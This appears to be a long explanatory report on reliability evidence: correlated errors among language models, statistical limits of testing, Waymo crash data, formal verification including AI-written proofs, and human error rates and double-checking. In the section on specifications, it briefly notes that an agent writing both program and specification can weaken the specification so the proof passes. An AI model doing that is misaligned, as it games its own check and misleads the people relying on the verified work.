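Two models from the same company or with the same architecture (the basic design of the network) make more similar mistakes, but the effects are modest. On the larger set of questions, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a company raised it by about 7. On the other set, sharing a company added only 2 points. Manrique and colleagues found that models resembled others of similar ability more than others from the same company. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish the correlations within model families from those between them.

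Accuracy has a larger effect in some of the data. On the smaller set of models, the estimates by Kim and colleagues imply that when two models from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation less accurate. A buyer who picks the most accurate models may therefore get the ones whose errors are least independent. One possible reason is that better models make fewer idiosyncratic mistakes, so more of their remaining errors are on questions that mislead all of them.

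Training data is a plausible cause, because developers use much of the same public text and a popular misconception can reach every model. But none of these studies varied the training data while holding everything else fixed, so nobody can say how much it contributes. Companies also disclose little about their data. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models.

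Question difficulty works as Eckhardt and Lee described, and can produce shared errors even without shared training. All 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this common tendency explained only about 17% of the error that a model's answers to a question shared. Some difficulty comes from the test itself. A few of the Colombian questions referred to a document the models did not have, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers flagged 5.5% of the reference answers to the estimation problems as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

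## What testing can show, and how long it takes

The direct way to measure how reliable something is, whether a pump or a committee of language models, is to run it many times and count the failures. This works well when failures are common. When they are rare, a system may be reliable enough even though nobody can run it long enough to show it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, a tester can rule out any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

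(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how many trials a reliability claim requires. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, testers need three times that many trials, or 30,000, without a failure. For 99% confidence the multiplier is 4.6 instead of 3, according to tables in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015). The same rule works for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of trials.

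A system that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. A program with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 meets it, but has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. A program ten times as reliable still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. The tester can allow some failures, but then needs more trials. With one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

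### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Engineers testing one unit would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 units running side by side, they would wait 114 years, but these computers are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten. Even 114 years is too short to establish the failure rate with confidence, because one failure is weak evidence about a rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement takes 30 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years on 10,000 units.

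Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in 1993 by asking what a clean record allows someone to predict. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, summarises the result. Suppose an assessor starts out treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates have become less plausible. Averaging over all the rates, weighted by how plausible each now is, gives

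P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To show that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the assessor would need about 10 billion hours without a failure.

These results limit how much reliability anyone can show before a system enters service, but the system may turn out to be far more reliable than that. Littlewood points out that the service records of recent civil aircraft have borne out their makers' earlier claims. But he adds that equally competent engineers made mistakes on Ariane 5.

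### Extrapolating from bug removal

Programs usually improve during testing, because programmers fix the bugs they find. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this improvement and extend it to estimate how reliable the latest version is. These models use all the evidence from earlier versions, so they might seem to need much less testing.

Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control requirement once its programmers had removed 23 bugs. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last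 bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Testers tend to start by finding the bugs that cause the most failures, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In an example from Littlewood, a command and control system had an estimated mean time to failure of 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of testing. After 130 failures and nearly 12 times as much testing, the estimate was only 3.6 times higher. An analysis of problem reports from large IBM systems found that about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester with one machine would almost certainly never see a given fault of this kind, but 10,000 customers would between them run into it about twice a year.

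Littlewood's more serious objection is that a repair can introduce a new fault. The earlier trend doesn't show how bad that fault might be, and most growth models assume that repairs work. For safety-critical software, he recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last change. The tester has to start the 30,000 trials again after every repair.

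### Systems that can be tested quickly

The million-year figure assumes that a test takes as long as real use. If a mission involves N inputs, each test takes time R, and the permitted failure probability per mission is q, the average time to the first failure is

T = R × N / q

A system that receives few inputs but responds quickly can be tested on centuries' worth of inputs in a short time. Butler and Finelli calculated test times for a ten-hour mission, with q at one in a billion and each test taking a tenth of a second.

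| Inputs in real use | Average test time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They considered the lower rows optimistic because programs that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and the tester also has to check every answer. The exception doesn't apply to flight-control software, because it needs about ten inputs a second to keep the aircraft stable.

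Many requirements are also less strict than one in a billion. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system for a control program already in use. It ran and checked 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer would need under eight minutes to run the 4.6 million failure-free tests required for a one-in-a-million claim at 99% confidence. If a program takes only three 8-bit numbers and three on-off switches as input, the same computer could test all 134 million combinations within a day, so the tester would not need statistics.

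Ashmore argues that even a rough estimate of software's failure rate can change where engineers spend money. In his example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third part has no backup. The mechanical part's failure rate is 1 in 100 and the third part's is 1 in 100,000. If the engineers assume that the software practically never fails, the third part looks like the main risk. If they can justify only 1 in 100 for the software, and the two failures are independent, the program and the mechanical part both fail in 1 in 10,000 cases. That is ten times the third part's failure rate, so the pair deserves attention first.

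### Combining tests with other evidence

Assessors usually know something about a program before they test it. Suppose experts are 90% sure that a program has no faults, and think that a faulty version would fail once in 10,000 uses. After 30,000 clean trials, the probability that it is faulty drops from 10% to about 0.6%. The experts should then expect one failure in about 1.8 million uses, although the rule of three alone supports only 1 in 10,000. If they had started out only 50% sure, they should expect one in about 210,000. Because the result depends heavily on their initial opinion, the experts need good reasons for it.

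Careful development procedures may be one reason to believe that a program is reliable. Littlewood accepts that such procedures are necessary, but found little data on how reliable the resulting programs are in use. Such data would also give only an average for similar projects, and a particular project could do worse. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the software that shuts down the reactor was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The assessors considered how the software had been developed, extensive tests and an automated analysis of the code, and concluded that this evidence supported only one failure in 1,000 demands. When they reassessed the safety of the whole plant, they found that this was enough.

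A second, much simpler system can support a stronger claim. Sizewell B has one, a hard-wired system that backs up about 100,000 lines of software. Call the complicated system A and the simple one B, and suppose that either can shut down the reactor. If B is perfect, meaning that it never fails, the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, the cautious assumption is that it fails whenever A does. Then

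P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the pair fails at most once in a million demands. To show this by testing the pair directly would take 3 million demands without a failure.

An assessor can multiply these two numbers, unlike the failure probabilities of two separately written programs, because the chance that B has any flaw is the same for every input. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, warn that an expert's estimates of the two numbers may still be linked, for example if the expert has misunderstood something that affects both. They argue that this is less of a problem when the failure is a missed deadline and engineers analyse the two systems' timing by different methods. But if the deadline itself is wrong, both systems can meet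 it and the aircraft can still crash. The 1% also usually depends on a proof or an expert's judgement.

### When old results stop applying

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to run critical software on an operating system that earlier customers have used for about 100 million hours without failure. Mathematically, he can count those hours in place of testing only if his own inputs follow exactly the same distribution as theirs.

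A small difference can ruin the claim. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If earlier users never entered that combination but the client's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, however good its record. Conditions that nobody thinks of as inputs can matter too. The developers of one program assured its assessors that it did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

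Requiring future uses to have exactly the same distribution as the tested ones is very strict, but the requirement can be relaxed. If a fraction s of future uses are of kinds missing from the test record, the upper bound on the failure probability rises by at most s. To claim a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, a tester therefore has to know that far fewer than one in 10,000 future uses will be of kinds the tests left out, and more testing of the same kind doesn't help establish that.

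Repetition and missed failures also weaken the evidence. If 30,000 trials consist of 300 situations repeated 100 times each, and the program always responds to a situation in the same way, they count as only 300 trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. If the checker notices only half of all failures, the bound given by the rule of three doubles, to six divided by the number of trials. An update, like a repair, can invalidate the whole record.

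### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% of its true value would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

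Aerospace engineers had made the same kind of calculation more than 20 years earlier. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the paper cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini. He also quoted the safety engineer Phil Koopman, who called the paper dated because researchers have since learned much more about the limits of such calculations.

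Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes involving its cars, regardless of fault, with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas. The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human crash rates as exact.

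| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The reductions differ by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. An earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93% in the newer study.

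Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it has to report the crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check them. The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for ordinary cars. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of such crashes that are never reported to police. This estimate is national and may not fit Waymo's cities, but without any correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons than they are.

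Crashes are more frequent late at night, but the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day because Waymo lacks suitable data on when people drive. The human average also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. That average is the right one for estimating the effect of replacing typical driving with Waymo, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected to an earlier edition of the figures because Waymo had covered only a tiny fraction of the distance Americans drive, which was about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023. This objection is weak for injuries, because the uncertainty depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo has had, and 183 is enough for a fairly precise rate. The article also notes that Waymo's cars sometimes travel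 empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. Waymo answers that this is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, since an empty car can still injure people outside it. The large fall in pedestrian injuries supports this answer.

There is much less evidence about deaths, which Waymo's comparison counts together with serious injuries. At the 2016 national average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no worse than the average. A single death would raise the upper bound on its rate to about 1.75 per 100 million miles. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against using it.

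If Waymo's serious crashes are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers, deaths should also have fallen by about 95%. But three serious crashes are too few to check this, and a software fault could cause rare, deadly accidents of a kind human drivers don't have.

Software updates make the problem worse. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between March and June 2026 and had roughly 25 injury crashes, so an update that doubled the injury rate would probably show up within a few months. At the national average rate, about half a death would be expected over the same distance. The fleet would need about 16 months at that pace to drive another 275 million miles, and the result would apply to a single version only if the software stayed the same throughout.

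## Proofs of correctness and certified development

Testing can't show that flight-control software fails less than once in a billion hours, so engineers who need that much reliability look for other evidence. They can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, or they can control how people write and check it.

### What a proof covers

In formal verification, engineers write the specification in a mathematical language, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it. Suppose a program has to return the larger of two 64-bit numbers. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs, too many to test, but a proof needs only two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first. Otherwise, it returns the second.

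Even this program needs a careful specification. The specification must require that the result is at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. Without the second condition, a program that always returned the largest possible 64-bit number would meet it.

In larger programs, much of the proof work goes into invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the program does. For example, an operating system may keep a list in which each entry points to the next one and back to the previous one. The proof has to show that no operation anywhere in the system leaves a broken link.

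### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a small version of the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a proof about its 8,700 lines of C code. They wrote an abstract specification of what each operation should do, and a detailed design. They then proved that the design does only what the specification allows, and that the C code does only what the design allows. The proof took 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C.

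If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, get stuck in an infinite loop or suffer a buffer overflow, whatever input a program sends it. In 2009, the team assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which turns C into machine code), 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and cache management were all correct. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler and showed that a correctly configured kernel stops programs from changing or learning each other's data without permission. None of these proofs can guarantee that the specification describes what users want.

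The effort went mostly into the proof, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the design meets the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code meets the design | 3 |

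The total comes to $362 per line of code. The team estimated that a similar kernel would cost $127 per line now that the tools exist, about twice the price of an ordinary kernel without that assurance. For conventional development to EAL6, the second-highest level of a security standard called the Common Criteria, they cite $1,000 per line. (Their 2009 paper said $10,000, which they later corrected as a typo.) The proof was cheap by that comparison, but the $1,000 figure is an industry rule of thumb rather than a measured cost.

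Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the kernel's C code before the proof of that code began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple typos, but even those could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Verifying changes to code can take a lot of work. One new operation that combined existing ones took a day to write and about a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants that many other operations relied on. Verification can also delay improvements in speed. In 2014, the verified code for sending a message took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the team's fastest unverified version.

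The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. As a baseline for code without a proof, Holzmann's rule of thumb is one remaining defect per 1,000 lines after normal reviews and tests, and one per 10,000 with exceptional effort. The project counts about 10,000 verified lines, so ordinary code of that size would have about ten defects and exceptionally careful code about one. If defects occur independently, the exceptionally careful code would have none 37% of the time. The clean record alone therefore can't show whether the proof achieved more than very good conventional work would have. A better comparison is with the unverified parts and versions of the same kernel, where the project has found defects.

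### Where verified software still failed

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. Researchers tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith doesn't provide the correct output for its programs, so the researchers compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs. They found bugs in every compiler, including CompCert, and reported 325 in total.

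Six of CompCert's bugs produced wrong machine code, all in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover. Two more came from a mistake in the mathematical description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, a separate program, caught the resulting errors. The testers found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages. According to seL4's account of the study, tests that used six years of processor time found no wrong machine code from the version of CompCert under development in early 2011.

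Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk or clients | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications and their tests | 2 |
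| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

One server, for example, treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Another used an algorithm that requires a reliable network, but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Two of the bugs in the tools could make them accept incorrect programs.

The team spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs, so finding none is good evidence that the proofs worked. The three systems were research prototypes, and commercial products might have a different mix of faults. The faulty specifications, tools and connecting code usually came to only a few hundred lines, so testing them takes little effort. The researchers built a testing toolkit that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

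### The aviation standard

Most safety-critical software has not been proved correct. Aircraft makers instead follow DO-178C, a standard that sets out how to plan, write, review and test software. Its stricter levels apply to software whose failure would be worse, as Verifysoft's *DO-178C Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* explains.

| Level | Effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
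|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition's separate effect on each decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No code coverage requirement |
| E | None | No code coverage requirement |

The Level A requirement is called modified condition/decision coverage. Say a program opens the spoilers on an aircraft's wings if there is weight on the wheels and either the pilot or the autopilot has armed the system. Four tests are enough:

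| Weight on wheels | Pilot armed it | Autopilot armed it | Spoilers open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in the weight on the wheels, so they show that this condition affects the decision. The first and third rows show the same for the pilot, and the last two for the autopilot. Level B would need only the top two rows. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests at Level A, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

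Engineers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests didn't run. Code that wasn't run may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code serves no purpose. But tests can run all the code and still not reveal a wrong requirement, like the one that crashed the Mars Polar Lander.

Public figures for the added cost come mostly from firms that sell services or tools. Hilderman (2014), in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, estimated that the previous edition, DO-178B, raised certification costs by 20–40%, and that DO-178C can add more. Synopsys gives a typical range of $25 to $100 per line. Industry estimates of programmers' output under DO-178B suggest a larger effect, with 25–64 lines a day at Level D, 15–40 at Level C and 8–20 at Level B. By those estimates, a line of code takes about twice as much labour at Level B as at Level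 C. Hilderman's firm, AFuzion, argues that the extra coverage testing at Level B adds little, because tests based on requirements already reach more than 80% of branches.

### The Space Shuttle's software

The Shuttle's four main computers ran identical programs, so one software fault could have disabled all of them. A separate backup system was available, but the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that no flight had needed it.

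Fishman (1996), in *They Write the Right Stuff*, profiled the group that maintained the main program. According to C2 Wiki's summary of the same title, the group had 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year. The program had more than 40,000 pages of specifications and 420,000 lines of code, which works out to about $83 per line each year. For a time, NASA also paid $3.2 million a year for independent checks.

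Each of the last three versions had only one known error. By Holzmann's rule of thumb, a program of 420,000 lines would have about 420 errors after ordinary development, or 42 with exceptional effort. But most of the code in each version had already flown. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), who studied 22 releases of the software, found that some of the usual defect measures don't apply to such a series. If a release changed 20,000 lines and introduced one error, a fairer error rate would be one per 20,000 lines. That is half the rate in Holzmann's best case, but 21 times the rate of one per 420,000 lines.

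The Shuttle group also had a generous budget and decades of experience with one program, so its record doesn't show how much each procedure contributed. Airliners have a good record too, but their software has to meet DO-178C or an equivalent, so there is no comparison group. They also rely on redundant equipment. AFuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* says a Level A system must be 100 times as reliable as a Level B system, and argues that most of the difference must come from redundancy.

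### Proofs written by AI

Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) reported in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that researchers still disagreed about whether formal verification was practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. The main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts this labour at half a person-day for every line of seL4, and expects AI to make verification mainstream by writing the proofs.

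Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, which are three systems for writing verified programs. Dafny finds more of the proof steps automatically than Lean does. On the narrower task of verifying Dafny programs, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. However, some earlier Dafny benchmarks used textbook exercises that averaged only 19 lines of code, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026).

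Larger software is harder to verify. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes an AI prover designed for seL4 and reports that the prover had a success rate of about 54% in one test. But researchers who guide AI agents closely have since finished proofs of whole systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Ebner had agents write and verify a JavaScript engine (*SafeJIT*, 2026).

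| | seL4, by hand | xv6, with AI | SafeJIT, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 | About 6,500 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million | 485,000 |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 | 75 |
| Effort | 20.5 person-years | 102 days | Four weeks, one researcher |

The two xv6 researchers spent less than seven person-months on the proof, even if both worked on it every day. They had to plan it in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official description of the processor.

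The theorems guarantee different things, so the effort of proving them isn't directly comparable. seL4's proof covers all the kernel behaviour described in its specification. SafeJIT's theorem guarantees only that the engine never crashes, so an engine whose arithmetic was always wrong could satisfy it. The xv6 theorem limits which outputs are allowed but doesn't require any output, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to run the system to check that it produced some.

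AI has not removed the extra work of changing verified code. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), a coding agent had to update its proofs whenever it changed a verified part of a compiler. The verified parts also ran more slowly than alternatives whose output a separate program checked on every run, because the agent had chosen designs that were easier to prove correct.

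### Why the specification becomes the main expense

A small, trusted program can check a million lines of proof so that nobody has to read them, though no program can verify that a specification matches what its author intended. Writing seL4's abstract specification took four person-months, less than 2% of the effort spent on verification. If AI cut the rest of that effort to a fiftieth, the specification would take up nearly half of the remaining effort.

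*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues that reviewers could read a 25-line specification instead of the code. That would save a lot of time where a specification that short is enough, but seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified, says the largest remaining risk is a specification that doesn't match the published standard.

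AI can also draft specifications cheaply. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a tool that writes them for C programs at about $0.62 per program, whereas specifying and verifying one real parser by hand took five months. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that writes simplified models of existing systems, which a computer then searches for states that break the rules. Across 48 systems, checking cost a median of $57 and took a median of 3.7 hours per system. But a tool that works from existing code can treat a bug as intended behaviour, and an agent that writes both a program and its specification can make the proof easier by writing a specification that requires too little of the program.

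*The Prover Is the Judge* proposes having independent agents work from the same standard, so that their disagreements expose misreadings. This would miss any misreading the agents share. When coding agents repeated the 1986 N-version experiment, they often made the same geometry mistake. The seL4 team tests its specification against what developers expect and proves security properties about it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich state their main theorem in terms of what a user types and sees. After the command "echo hello world", for example, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A reader can check that requirement without understanding the kernel, but it covers only the commands they specified. For general AI, it may not be possible to write down the requirement.

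## How reliable people are, and what checking them costs

When nobody can write down exactly what a system must do, organisations rely on people to do the work or to judge it. People can be extremely reliable, but much of that reliability comes from their tools and surroundings. A second person also often misses the same mistakes as the first.

### How good people can be

About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which would mean one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions. A similar estimate suggests that McDonald's staff, who serve 70 million people a day, shout a racial slur at about one customer in 2.5 billion.

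Both figures depend on guesses. According to an article in Scientific American, human drivers might crash once in a billion chances or once in a trillion. Nobody can count the collisions they avoid, because people rarely notice them. Most driving decisions are also not matters of life and death, since a driver who drifts out of her lane can usually steer back. If drivers slip once in 1,000 decisions, then one death per 10 billion decisions means that only one slip in 10 million kills anybody. Drivers' own corrections, other drivers' reactions, wide lanes, good brakes and airbags keep the rest from being fatal.

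Several commenters on the post made this objection, crediting road and vehicle engineers with some of the drivers' reliability and noting that surgery was much deadlier before surgeons had today's tools, procedures and training. Another argued that the comparison favors human strengths, because jobs that people could not do reliably would not exist or would demand less. One commenter replied that if people can use all this support and AI systems can't, people are still the more reliable choice for those jobs. That is true, though Cook warned that precautions designed around human mistakes may not catch the mistakes an AI system makes.

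### Error rates for single actions

Engineers who assess nuclear plants need error rates for much smaller actions, such as turning a switch or reading a gauge. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), a course for the US nuclear regulator, puts ordinary performance at one error in 100 to one in 1,000 actions. Exceptionally good performance is one error in 10,000 to one in 100,000, which is better than some hardware. In poor conditions, people may fail one time in ten or even every time. Boring and Gertman warn analysts against assuming lower rates than these.

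They also warn against applying a rate to the wrong kind of task. The first movement of Mozart's piano concerto K. 453 has 3,996 critical keystrokes. At the standard rates for routine, repetitive actions, a concert pianist would play 12 to 40 wrong notes, which would ruin her reputation. To have an even chance of a perfect performance, she could make only about one error in 5,800 keystrokes. A pianist has rehearsed the piece as a whole and hears every note, so playing it has little in common with operating 3,996 separate switches.

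Analysts most often estimate error rates with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Alan Swain and Henry Guttman described it in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst breaks a job into small actions and looks up an error rate for each one. The rates come from reactor control rooms, weapons factories and chemical plants, and experts estimate those that are missing. The analyst multiplies each rate by up to ten to allow for stress, the type of task and inexperience, and adjusts it if one error makes another more likely. Finally, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that leads to failure and adds the results.

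In one of Boring and Gertman's examples, operators have to respond to an alarm by closing either of two valves. They fail to respond to the alarm once in 1,000 times and forget what it requires equally often. They fail to close the first valve 1% of the time, and when that happens, half the time they also fail to close the second. The total probability of failure is about 0.7%. If they missed each valve independently 1% of the time, it would be only 0.21%.

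In official statistics, most accidents are attributed to human error. Boring and Gertman cite estimates that it was a root cause of 65–85% of incidents in commercial nuclear power and about 90% at sea. But they also present the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's view that human error is a symptom of deeper trouble and that an investigation should start there. For example, if ten operators in a row misread a badly designed gauge, replacing the gauge will help more than retraining the next operator.

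### How much a second checker adds

Two checkers who each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in 10,000 if they failed independently. They rarely do, because they read the same label, work under the same pressure and trust each other. THERP allows for this with the formula

P(second misses, given that the first missed) = a + (1 − a)k

where k is the second checker's own miss rate and a is a weight for dependence. The handbook gives five levels. At the moderate level a is 1/7, so the formula becomes (1 + 6k)/7, and a checker who normally misses 1% of errors will miss 15% of those the first checker missed.

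| Dependence | Weight a | Second checker misses | The pair misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,680 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 198 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

At moderate dependence, paying for a second checker gains an employer less than one extra nine of reliability. Hiring a more accurate second checker hardly helps, because even if that checker's own miss rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the pair would still miss about one error in 700. As in the beta-factor model of hardware failures, shared causes of failure limit the gain, so making the second check more different from the first helps more.

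Swain and Guttman gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended that others revise them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years, according to Yang and Park (2026) in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Yang and Park estimated *a* from the mistakes of student operators on a simplified nuclear simulator. For eight pairs of actions, it ranged from 20% to 100%, above the moderate level in every case. These estimates are rough because each comes from only one or two occasions when both actions failed. The list includes only pairs that failed together at least once, which makes dependence look stronger. The experiment measured successive actions by one operator, and two people might depend on each other less.

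The US regulator, the NRC, has developed a newer model in which analysts work out how the first failure changes the situation for whoever acts next. For example, an operator who misdiagnoses a leak may lead the whole crew to the wrong page of the emergency procedures. Some analysts also set a minimum for the combined probability of several human errors, in case they have overlooked a connection between them.

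### Double-checking drugs

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is 5 milligrams of morphine" and the second agrees.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should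 keep using independent checks judiciously. The review does not rule this out, because only three of its studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

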